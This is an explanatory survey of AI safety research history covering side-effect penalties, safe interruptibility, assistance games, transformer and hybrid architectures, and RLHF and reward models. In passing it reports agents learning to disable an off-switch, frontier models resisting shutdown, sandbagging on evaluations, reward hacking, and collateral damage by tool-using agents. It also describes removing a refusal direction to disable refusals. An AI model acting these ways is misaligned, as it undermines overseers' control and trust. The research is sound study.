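In the gridworld with the box, the agent earns 45 by pushing the box permanently into a corner and 43 by taking a detour that leaves it movable. Suppose the push makes 40% of states unreachable and the detour 5%. If the penalty is λ times the fraction of states made unreachable, the detour scores higher when 43 − 0.05λ > 45 − 0.4λ, which holds for any λ above about 5.7.

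Attainable utility preservation, a related measure, uses a range of other goals in place of states. It penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to achieve those goals, as *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) explains. *Low impact agency* (2023) shows that both measures are special cases of one formula.

These methods are hard to apply to language models because a program can work out which states of a small grid remain reachable, but nobody can list the states of an email account connected to the internet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adapts attainable utility preservation by allowing any scoring function in place of Q-values and by adjusting λ during use. Such transfer is unusual. Researchers have mostly dealt with side effects in language model agents by testing finished systems, according to *Small agents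 should know what their tools do* (2026), whereas RL researchers built the penalty into training.

Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's "empowerment", a measure of how much its actions can influence its future. They saw flaws in this, since a button that cuts power to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) instead uses the measure to evaluate capability, and finds that it closely tracks average task performance.

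The problem returned once language models could use tools. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task came with a list of the changes the user had authorised, and a program counted any other change as collateral damage. Collateral damage occurred in 15.2% of runs, from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but that figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first and the scoring counted the goal as met whatever the model did. With clear requests, 4.1% of successful runs caused collateral damage. A list of authorised changes avoids having to define impact in general, but someone has to write a new list for every task.

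### Off-switches and assistance games

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong asked how to stop an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. In their example, a robot earns 0.6 for sorting a box indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff switch the robot off and bring it in. If we treat each trip as one job, going outside earns 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

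Orseau and Armstrong proposed treating an interruption as a temporary change of policy that people force on the agent, not as part of its environment. Q-learning then needs no change. Its update uses the value of the best action in the next state. That action is still carrying a box, which is worth 1, even if the robot actually had to stop. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action the agent actually took, so forced stops lower its estimate to 0.5. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, given enough exploration, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safe too. The gridworld results agreed, since A2C learned to disable the off-switch and Rainbow, which uses Q-learning, did not.

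The theorem has had little practical use for language models. Developers usually train them with methods that adjust the policy directly, as A2C does, and the proof for Q-learning doesn't cover these methods. The theorem also concerns what agents learn from being interrupted, while a language model may resist shutdown without having experienced one in training. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, discusses the early theory alongside a 2025 experiment in which unfinished tasks led some frontier models to resist shutdown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still lists interruptibility as a principle but recommends shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong and extends interruptibility to groups of agents, where stopping one agent requires tracking every task it has passed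 to others.

Another approach was to give the agent a reason to accept correction. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a human and a robot play a game with identical payoffs, but only the human knows the reward function, so the robot has to learn it from the human's actions. Suppose the robot believes that a plan is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. If it acts at once, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it lets the human veto the plan, its expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 = 6, because the human will stop the plan if it is bad. The argument depends on the robot being uncertain and the human choosing well.

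Assistance games were very hard to solve. The original method needed a set of actions that grew exponentially with the number of possible reward functions. With 5 human actions and 10 possible reward functions, there are 5¹⁰, or nearly 10 million, ways to match an action to each function. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues removed this exponential factor in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). *AssistanceZero* (2025) later trained a building assistant for the video game Minecraft that outperformed assistants trained much as language models are, but it left language models to future work. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for a version of the game and shows that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a better approximation than about 63% unless a widely held conjecture in complexity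 theory is false.

By then developers had adopted a simpler method, which learns a reward from people's comparisons of outputs. In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues had hoped that learned rewards would be a "one-stop solution" to the problems of off-switches, side effects and absent supervisors. If people could teach an agent that disabling its off-switch is bad, researchers would need no special theorem or penalty to prevent it. So researchers were already looking to replace such theorems and penalties before language models became dominant.

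### Which problems lasted

Safety problems have mostly outlasted the methods designed to solve them. Reward hacking, side effects and interruptibility all reappeared in language models, but most of those methods did not. Scalable oversight became central to training on human judgements. The absent supervisor problem, in which an agent behaves differently when unsupervised, reappeared in a new form in experiments where language models deliberately underperform on evaluations.

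Safe exploration is the clearest exception. Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five problems, but it mattered most for agents that learn by trying unfamiliar actions. A large language model can usually work out, before a robot moves, that the robot should stay away from water. Researchers now worry more that language models explore too little during RL. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) says it is unclear which exploration techniques from deep RL, if any, will scale to them. The whisky test is also much less relevant now. Rainbow drank the whisky because Q-learning assumes the agent will act perfectly afterwards, a quirk of that algorithm.

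Problems that depend on how an agent learns can therefore disappear along with that learning method. Those caused by a gap between what people want and what they reward or check have lasted longer, although broad names such as "reward hacking" remain in use partly because people apply them to new behaviour.

Leike, Martic and colleagues argued in 2017 that ordinary training tends to fix robustness problems, because a more robust agent earns more reward, but gives the agent no incentive to correct a faulty reward. Çağatan and Zhao's training runs fit this prediction fairly well. RL steadily improved the Qwen models' scores in the lava world, where the visible reward was also the true goal. On the island, most runs still failed because the models mistook water for the goal. In the boat race, the same training raised the visible score, but the boat kept going back and forth.

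## The transformer, 2017 to the present

The transformer took over machine translation in 2017, most other language tasks in 2018 and the main image benchmarks in 2021. No other architecture is known to have displaced it by December 2026, so it has led in language for at least eight years. Developers changed the architecture a great deal in that time. In one of the largest models of 2026, about three quarters of the layers do not use the original kind of attention, and it is debatable whether such a model is still a transformer.

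### How attention works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An attention layer multiplies that list by three tables of learned weights, which gives a query, a key and a value. A large dot product between one token's query and another's key means that the second token matters to the first. The value is the information that then passes between them. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into tables Q, K and V, the calculation is

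output = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

where d is the length of each query. Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the results are positive weights that add up to 1. In a language model, a token can draw only on itself and on earlier tokens.

In the sentence "Rivers flood banks", with d = 4, the query for "banks" might be (2, 0, 2, 0). These numbers are invented to stand in for the values a real model would learn.

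| Token | Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rivers | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| flood | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| banks | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 |

The output for "banks" is 0.67 times the value of "rivers", plus 0.09 times the value of "flood", plus 0.24 times its own value. Later layers can use this mixture to interpret "banks" as riversides rather than businesses. Without the division by √d, "rivers" would get a weight of 0.87. Query vectors with more entries tend to produce larger dot products, and the division stops softmax from putting nearly all the weight on one token.

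An attention head consists of one set of query, key and value tables. A layer runs many heads in parallel, and each can learn to connect tokens in a different way.

The layer then adds its result to the token's existing list of numbers. A feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, does the same. If Fₗ is the computation in layer l, then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Fₗ(hₗ₋₁)

This running total is called the residual stream. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a technical guide by the developers of software for running language models, compares it to a single draft that every layer edits in turn. The final list is the original plus everything the layers added, and the model uses it to score each possible next token. Researchers can therefore split a score into approximate contributions from individual layers and heads.

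### The cost of long inputs

The first token needs one dot product per attention head, the second needs two, and so on. A text of N tokens therefore needs about N²/2 per head, or about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and 500 billion for a million.

Memory also grows, but only in proportion to the sequence length, because the model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache while it generates text.

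GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model in 2020, could take in only 2,048 tokens. Researchers proposed dozens of more efficient forms of attention, which Gwern Branwen collected in a bibliography. In mid-2023, Branwen judged that none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches.

### From GPT-2 to the open models of 2026

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, make it possible to follow the architecture in detail. Raschka (2025), in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, set OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 beside recent open models and remarked on how similar their structure still was. All of them stack dozens of nearly identical blocks. Each block has an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer, and both add their results to the residual stream. Most of the individual parts have changed:

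| Part | GPT-2 (2019) | Common in open models of 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | A learned vector for each position | Rotation of queries and keys by position |
| Keys and values | Separate for every head | Shared between heads, or compressed |
| Feed-forward layer | One network for every token | Many "experts", of which each token uses a few |
| Reach of attention | All earlier tokens in every layer | Often limited or approximate in most layers |

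The feed-forward change is called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. In each of these layers, a small router picks 8 of 256 experts, and one additional expert is always active.

Developers have restricted models' use of attention in several ways. In Google's Gemma 3, five of every six layers attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. Other models, called hybrids, replace attention in most layers with a recurrent memory. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) reviewed ten releases from January and February 2026 and found no agreement on which approach to use. Alibaba's Qwen team first tried a hybrid as a side project, then adopted it for its main model, Qwen3.5. MiniMax M2.5 used ordinary attention in every layer. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to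 many models, it was far more popular than two larger rivals released within weeks of it.

### Kimi K3 and its fixed-size memory

The largest known hybrid is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced in July 2026. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, accepts a million tokens and trailed only two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Of its 93 layers, 69 use a recurrent method called Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), and 24 use full attention with compressed keys and values. The first 92 layers form 23 groups, each with three KDA layers followed by one full-attention layer, and the last layer also uses full attention.

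KDA is a form of linear attention, in which the amount of computation grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each head keeps a table S of 128 by 128 numbers, however long the text is. In the simplest version of linear attention, the model stores a token by adding k·vᵀ to S, where k is the token's key and v its value, and reads the table by computing Sᵀq for a query q. If k has length one, a query equal to k returns v.

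The simple version can't correct itself. Suppose a text says that someone lives in Beijing and later that the person has moved to Shanghai. The model may store both cities under nearly the same key and get a blend of the two when it reads the table. With the plain numbers 1 and 4 in place of the cities, it reads 5. KDA uses three steps instead:

1. Multiply each row of S by its own factor α, between 0 and 1, so that old content fades.
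2. Read what the faded table returns for the new key, r = Sᵀk.
3. Write only the difference, S ← S + βk(v − r)ᵀ, where β between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the new value replaces the old.

Suppose the stored value is 1, the new value is 4, every α is 0.9 and β is 0.5. The old value decays to 0.9, and the new reading is 0.9 + 0.5 × (4 − 0.9) = 2.45. With β = 1 it would be exactly 4.

The factor α plays the same role as the forget gate in an LSTM. But the model computes α and β from the current token, not from the memory's previous contents, and the memory never passes through a function like tanh. Developers can therefore train KDA on whole chunks of text at once, which removes the main practical drawback of older recurrent networks.

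A table of fixed size still has limited room. Two keys don't interfere if they are at right angles, but a space of 128 dimensions can hold only 128 keys that are all at right angles to one another. When two keys are 60 degrees apart, reading one also returns half of what the model stored under the other. K3's full attention layers keep a separate entry for every token, so the model can look up an exact detail from much earlier in the text.

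According to SGLang, the KDA memory takes up about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight graphics processors. The cache for the 24 full-attention layers grows by about 27 kilobytes per token, so it becomes larger than the KDA memory after about 2,000 tokens and reaches 27 gigabytes at a million tokens. If all 93 layers used full attention, the cache would be about 105 gigabytes at a million tokens.

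Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, a little over three months after K3. The new model has no full attention layers. Raschka explains in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that it keeps K3's 69 KDA layers but uses sparse attention in the other 24. For each query, a learned component picks up to 2,048 earlier positions, about 0.2% of a million-token text. The other tokens stay available for the next step.

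### Opposite conclusions on the same day

K3 differs from earlier models in too many ways to tell how much the hybrid design contributed. The best evidence comes from a smaller experiment by the same company. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares a KDA hybrid with a full-attention model. Both have 48 billion parameters, use 3 billion of them per token, and were trained with the same recipe on the same 1.4 trillion tokens.

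| Test | Full attention | KDA hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 47.2 | 51.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| RULER (finding and combining facts in long inputs) | 81.3 | 84.3 |
| Frames (questions that need several documents) | 60.5 | 58.8 |
| Average of eight long-context scores | 52.2 | 54.5 |

The team also compared different mixes of layers at a smaller scale, holding computation fixed, and measured perplexity on new text (lower is better). Perplexity was 5.65 with three KDA layers per full-attention layer, 5.66 with equal numbers, 5.82 with fifteen KDA layers per full-attention layer, and 5.77 with full attention alone. These small differences suggest that some full attention helps but that using it everywhere wastes computation. With a million tokens of input, the hybrid could generate text up to six times as fast as full attention alone.

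Zhang and colleagues work for the company that developed KDA, and they ran the tests in-house. Even so, they held the data and training recipe constant, which few architecture comparisons of this size do. The main uncertainty is whether the result applies to much larger models.

*Kimi Linear* came out on October 30, 2025. The same day, another Chinese company, MiniMax (2025), explained why it had instead used full attention throughout its MiniMax M2 model. Its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01, had combined full attention with a simpler recurrent method called Lightning Attention.

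Haohai Sun explains the decision in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?*, the company's own account. The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the standard tests of its day, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team designed a measure of this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't be sure that the measure would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Linear attention was also more prone to errors from low-precision arithmetic, and its software was immature.

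MiniMax then tried to switch a partly trained model from full attention to short attention windows. The further training made it noticeably worse on long inputs. Sun's team concluded that many of the attention heads that retrieve distant information had formed early in training and could hardly change afterwards.

The two accounts are compatible. Zhang and colleagues tested a newer method at a moderate size, and in their small synthetic tests another recurrent method without the correction step failed every task, so MiniMax's trouble may have come partly from its older design. K3 later showed that a hybrid can work at 2.8 trillion parameters. But Moonshot has not published a full-attention model of the same size for comparison, so K3 could still have the kind of hidden weakness MiniMax feared. By May 2026 MiniMax was itself preparing to move from full attention to a model with sparse attention,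 according to VentureBeat's *MiniMax teases upcoming M3 model with new sparse attention mechanism*.

### Does a hybrid count as a replacement?

The mathematics doesn't settle whether a model that mixes linear and full attention is a transformer. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (2026) proves that a linear attention layer is a recurrent layer with a large hidden state, yet it calls a model with both kinds of layer a "hybrid Transformer". *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* likewise lists K3 as a mixture-of-experts transformer. But 69 of K3's 93 layers (74%) use linear attention, so someone who counted layers could just as well call it a recurrent network with some attention.

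Moonshot's *Kimi Linear* described its layers as a drop-in replacement that needed no change to existing caching software. But LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that most of the usual assumptions "break somewhere" when running K3. For example, software for ordinary transformers lets two requests that begin with the same text share one cache, because later tokens never alter earlier entries. KDA overwrites its memory at every token, so each request needs a private copy.

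K3 didn't reach the top of the main benchmarks, and its developers kept attention layers, feed-forward layers and training by next-token prediction. The change is better described as a merger, like the one between convolution and attention in vision, than as a displacement. This distinction matters less to a safety researcher whose tool reads attention patterns, because the tool already can't be used on three quarters of K3's layers.

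OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models, so outsiders cannot tell whether they have made a similar change. Google's open Gemma models and OpenAI's open gpt-oss models limit attention to a short window in some layers, but the companies may build their main products differently.

### A bet that ends on January 1, 2027

The researchers Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush made a public bet on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still hold the best results on most benchmarked language tasks on January 1, 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush bet against it. The bet was still open in early December 2026.

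Forecasters have disagreed widely about the bet. On the play-money prediction site Manifold, the market *Is attention all you need?* copies the bet's terms. Its chance of a transformer win was 56% in August 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The forecasting site Metaculus (2024) asked nearly the same question about "transformer models" and showed 98% in November 2025, from 19 forecasters.

The wording can't easily explain this gap, because "Transformer models" on Metaculus sounds stricter than "Transformer-like", and a stricter condition should get a lower probability. Manifold traders may have worried about how the result would be judged, or may have left a small play-money price uncorrected. Neither number deserves much weight.

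The wording could still decide the outcome if a hybrid leads. One trader asked Rush about mixtures of experts and reported that they count as long as the experts are transformers, but that doesn't cover a model in which most layers are recurrent. A separate market, Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, avoids the problem by counting any model in which attention, including linear attention, does most of the mixing between tokens. K3 would pass that test but fail one that required ordinary softmax attention in most layers.

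A judge would also need to know the architecture of whichever model holds most of the records, and the developer of a closed model may never disclose it. Still, Frankle looks likely to win, because "Transformer-like" is loose enough to include K3 and no model without attention is known to lead the main language benchmarks.

### Challengers

Some researchers want to change more than the attention layers. In text diffusion, the model starts from a passage of blanks and fills in many positions at once over several rounds, which can be much faster than writing one token after another. In 2025, Shen Nie and colleagues presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model of this kind that performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 of the same size. Later that year Ant Group released a version with 100 billion parameters, although its developers started from an existing next-token model instead of training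 from scratch.

Latent reasoning means doing more computation before each word without writing out the steps. One method runs the same layers repeatedly. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters on 800 billion tokens. Looping makes better use of a given number of parameters, but it may not make better use of computation. *Does the Mixer Matter?* (2026) cites a finding that looped transformers close only 34% to 50% of the gap to an ordinary model with the same amount of computation. This approach particularly interests safety researchers because they can't read reasoning that a model never writes down.

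Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks, makes the most sweeping criticism, arguing that predicting text can't give a system an adequate understanding of the physical world. LeCun proposes using a world model instead, which learns to predict an abstract summary of what will happen next and can use those predictions to plan. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in June 2025, is a model of this type with about 1.2 billion parameters. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of video and then used it to plan the movements of robot arms. In January 2025 LeCun predicted that the current language model paradigm would last another three to five years, or until sometime between 2028 and 2030.

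These published models are far smaller than K3, so they don't show what the approaches could do with a comparable budget. All of them also contain transformer layers. LLaDA uses a transformer to fill in the blanks, the looped model repeats transformer layers, and V-JEPA 2 processes video with a vision transformer. If one of these approaches became dominant, it would replace next-token prediction or written reasoning first, and the transformer might well remain part of it.

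The largest laboratories are now interested in new architectures. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 transformer paper, left Google, where he was co-leading the Gemini models, to head architecture research at OpenAI. Huxiu's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) presents the move as part of a search for the transformer's successor. It cites a Google DeepMind paper that criticises transformers for keeping poor track of things that change, such as the state of a guessing game over several turns. The appointment suggests that OpenAI sees room to improve on the current architecture, but it is weak evidence that a successor is near, because Shazeer could equally spend his time improving transformers.

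### Safety work built on heads and the residual stream

Much of the interpretability research of the past five years depends on the transformer's residual stream and attention heads. In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described the residual stream as a shared channel that attention heads read from and write to. The next year their group studied induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in a text. If "Anna Kowalski" appeared earlier and the latest word is "Anna", an induction head attends to "Kowalski" and raises its score as the next word. Kevin Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 predicts who received an object in a simple sentence, and assigned roles to 26 attention heads.

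Other methods focus on the residual stream rather than individual heads. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the stream, for instance to detect a harmful request. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depended largely on a single direction in the stream. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. Researchers can use this finding to study refusal, but anyone with the weights can also use it to disable refusal easily.

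A KDA layer has no list of attention weights to inspect, since its memory has no separate entry for each token. Researchers could reconstruct something similar, because every reading of the memory is a sum of earlier values, and the equations in *Kimi Linear* give the factor that multiplies each one. These factors can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so they can't be read as shares, as ordinary attention weights can. Calculating all of them would also require computation that grows with the square of the text's length, which KDA avoids. Experiments are needed to determine how well existing tools work on recurrent layers in practice.

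K3 also changes the residual stream, which most other hybrids leave unchanged. Its designers divided the 93 layers into eight blocks, and the model saves a summary of each. Instead of the usual running total, a layer receives a weighted mixture of the original token vector, the summaries of earlier blocks and the output so far from its own block. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) counts 186 places in the released model where this happens, each mixing at most nine vectors.

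This affects some methods more than others. A researcher can still train a probe, because the input to each layer is still a list of 7,168 numbers. They can also still split a score into contributions from each layer, but they have to record the mixing weights. Removing a direction at one layer becomes less reliable, since a later layer can recover it from a saved summary. Arditi's group also removed the direction by editing the weights so that no part of the model could write to it. That method should still work, because mixing vectors that lack the direction can't reintroduce it.

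## Reinforcement learning from human feedback, 2017 to the present

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began partly as safety research, whereas most safety research described so far dealt with methods that other people had built for better performance. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed RLHF in 2017 on video games and simulated robots, in part because they worried about agents pursuing badly specified rewards. Five years later it became the standard way to turn a language model into a useful assistant.

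### From a comparison to a reward

People often can't write down a reward for what they want, but they can usually tell which of two attempts is better. RLHF turns those judgements into a reward:

1. A person looks at two outputs, A and B, and picks the better one.
2. A separate network, the reward model, learns to give each output a score r that predicts such choices.
3. RL changes the original model so that its outputs get higher scores.

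The scores and the choices are linked by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Reward models in RLHF are usually trained with the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the gap between two responses' scores predicts how often people prefer the higher-scoring one. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' ratings to predict how often the stronger one wins.

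Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. It then predicts that a person will choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31, and training moves the scores slightly further apart. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other almost three times as hard. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it.

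For language models, the third step includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = r − β ln(π/π₀)

Here π is the probability the model now gives its answer, π₀ is the probability the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and answer A has become 20 times as likely, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 20 = 0.30, so A's reward is 1.2 instead of 1.5. The reward model was trained only on text like the starting model's, and its scores become unreliable on text that is very different.

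### Five years from Atari to InstructGPT

Researchers had tried learning from preferences before, but on much simpler tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) asked people to compare pairs of video clips lasting one or two seconds. With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500 comparisons per Atari game, the agent did well on some games but never got past the first level of Qbert. Each experiment with human feedback took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of a person's time. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, for which nobody had a good reward function, from 900 comparisons in under an hour.

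| Year | Model | Task | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Small networks trained from scratch | Simulated robots and Atari games | 700 pairs per robot task, 5,500 per game |
| 2019 | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Continuing stories, summarising | 5,000 for style, 60,000 for summaries |
| 2020 | GPT-3-style models, 1.3 and 6.7 billion | Summarising Reddit posts | 64,832 pairs |
| 2022 | GPT-3, 1.3 to 175 billion | Instructions from customers | Rankings of four to nine answers for about 33,000 prompts |

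In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent imitated human play before it learned from comparisons, and developers later trained language models in the same order.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) moved the method to transformers by applying it to GPT-2. The paper added the drift penalty because a model trained only to maximise the score would have written incoherent text. GPT-2 had already learned grammar and vocabulary in pre-training, so 5,000 judgements, each picking the best of four continuations, were enough to change its style. People preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to the original model's 86% of the time.

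Training models to summarize required more data and more careful labelling. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on Reddit posts. People preferred its summaries to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only been trained to imitate human summaries. The RLHF models wrote longer summaries, which explains part of their advantage.

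InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost any written instruction. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and rank the model's outputs. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons, which makes it an efficient way to collect them. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, but GPT-3 had not been trained to follow instructions, and some of the gain came from the example answers. In a stricter test against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only on example answers, raters preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

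InstructGPT's output also contained made-up facts about half as often as GPT-3's on tasks such as summarising a given text (21% against 41%), but it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias. It lost some accuracy on standard language benchmarks, which Ouyang and colleagues called an "alignment tax". They recovered most of the loss by mixing ordinary next-word training into the RL stage.

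The networks, the RL algorithm and the software changed, but the method still used comparisons, the same preference formula and RL against a learned score. Later work only partly supported one finding from 2017. When Christiano and colleagues collected feedback only at the start of training, a Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it played endless rallies. They concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent changes. Ziegler and colleagues found that continued feedback mattered for summaries but not for style, and most of InstructGPT's comparisons were of outputs from models not yet trained with RL.

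RLHF survived the change of architecture because it only requires outputs that people can compare. It also helped that the same people worked on it before and after the change. Paul Christiano co-wrote the main paper at every stage in the table. The older work on adversarial attacks did not have this continuity of researchers.

### When RLHF dominated

The point at which RLHF became dominant is harder to date than it is for an image classifier, because RLHF's results depend on people's judgements and no shared contest records them. The best date is 2022, when OpenAI published the InstructGPT results in March and launched ChatGPT in November. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still describes training a reward model and then applying RL as the standard framework.

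Reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check became a leading source of progress around the start of 2025. For two to three years before that, RLHF was the main way to improve a pre-trained model. RLHF has no clear end date for tasks where a program can't check the answer, such as giving advice or writing in a suitable tone, but developers have replaced many of its parts.

### Doing without the reward model

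Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed both the separate reward model and the RL stage. Their method, DPO, starts from a known result. If a model maximises reward minus the drift penalty, its best possible probabilities are

π = π₀ × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1. Nobody can compute Z in practice, because there are far too many answers. But we can rearrange the equation to get the reward:

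r = β ln(π/π₀) + β ln Z

Two answers to the same prompt share the same Z, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Putting the difference into the preference formula gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β ln(π_A/π₀_A) − β ln(π_B/π₀_B))

The language model's own probabilities replace the reward model, so developers can train the language model on a fixed set of comparisons with an ordinary loss. At the start of training, both ratios are 1 and the prediction is 0.5. With β = 0.1, reaching the 0.73 of the earlier example requires A to become about 22,000 times more likely relative to B, which is only about 5% per token in an answer of 200 tokens. In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as standard RLHF or better.

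Other developers kept the reward but replaced the human judge. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which people write principles instead of labelling each pair of answers, and a language model uses those principles to judge which answer is less harmful. AI judges are cheap and fast, but *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the trained model may inherit their biases.

### Preference training in 2025 and 2026

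Recent technical reports describe combining these ideas. According to a summary of Moonshot AI's 2025 report, *Kimi K2*, the model compared pairs of its own answers against lists of criteria called rubrics. Its developers had first trained it as a judge on existing preference data. Rubrics can also be used to score an answer directly. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) defines the reward as a weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. If naming a drug's main side effect counts for 2 points and staying under 200 words counts for 1, a longer answer that names the side effect earns 2 out of 3.

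*GLM-5* (2026), the report on another Chinese model, describes a general stage of this kind that follows separate RL stages for reasoning and agent tasks. That stage combines fixed rules, reward models that output a single score, and language models that give written judgments. The developers found the single-score models efficient but easier to exploit than the language models, whose judgments were noisier. They also added answers written by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to make the output verbose and formulaic.

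*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) went further and dropped single-score reward models. The same network writes answers and judges them against rubrics, and RL improves both abilities. The paper reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. A possible weakness is that the model may miss the same mistakes when judging an answer as it did when writing it.

Older versions of the pipeline remain in use. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, has a stage labelled RLHF that uses a publicly available reward model and no new human labels. Its developers chose RL over DPO so that the reward would apply to the model's current answers rather than to a fixed dataset. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human comparisons to train a model that writes rubrics, then uses those rubrics to train a research agent.

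Preference training is therefore still common, but people judge fewer of the answers directly. Their comparisons increasingly train an automated judge, or the program that writes the judge's criteria. This evidence comes mostly from developers who release their models' weights.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

A model trained hard enough against an imperfect reward model will start to exploit its errors. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a forum post, retells the story of an OpenAI model that was trained to write positive text and ended up describing wedding parties whatever the prompt was. Stiennon and colleagues measured the same effect in summaries. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries, but after heavy training the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with what people preferred.

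Human labels are too expensive to map this decline in detail, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human labellers and treated its labels as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised language models against these smaller models, and measured how the gold score changed.

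They measured drift as the average of ln(π/π₀) over the new model's answers, and called its square root d. The gold score followed

best of n: d(α − βd)
reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the penalty strength). "Best of n" means generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score for best of n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5. At d = 5 it is back to zero, no better than the starting model, even though the smaller reward model may still report improvement. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

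Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training but didn't exploit the reward model noticeably more. The drift penalty had only the same effect as stopping training earlier, though Gao and colleagues cautioned that this result might depend on their settings. The gold model is also a simplified substitute for people, who make errors that it may not reproduce.

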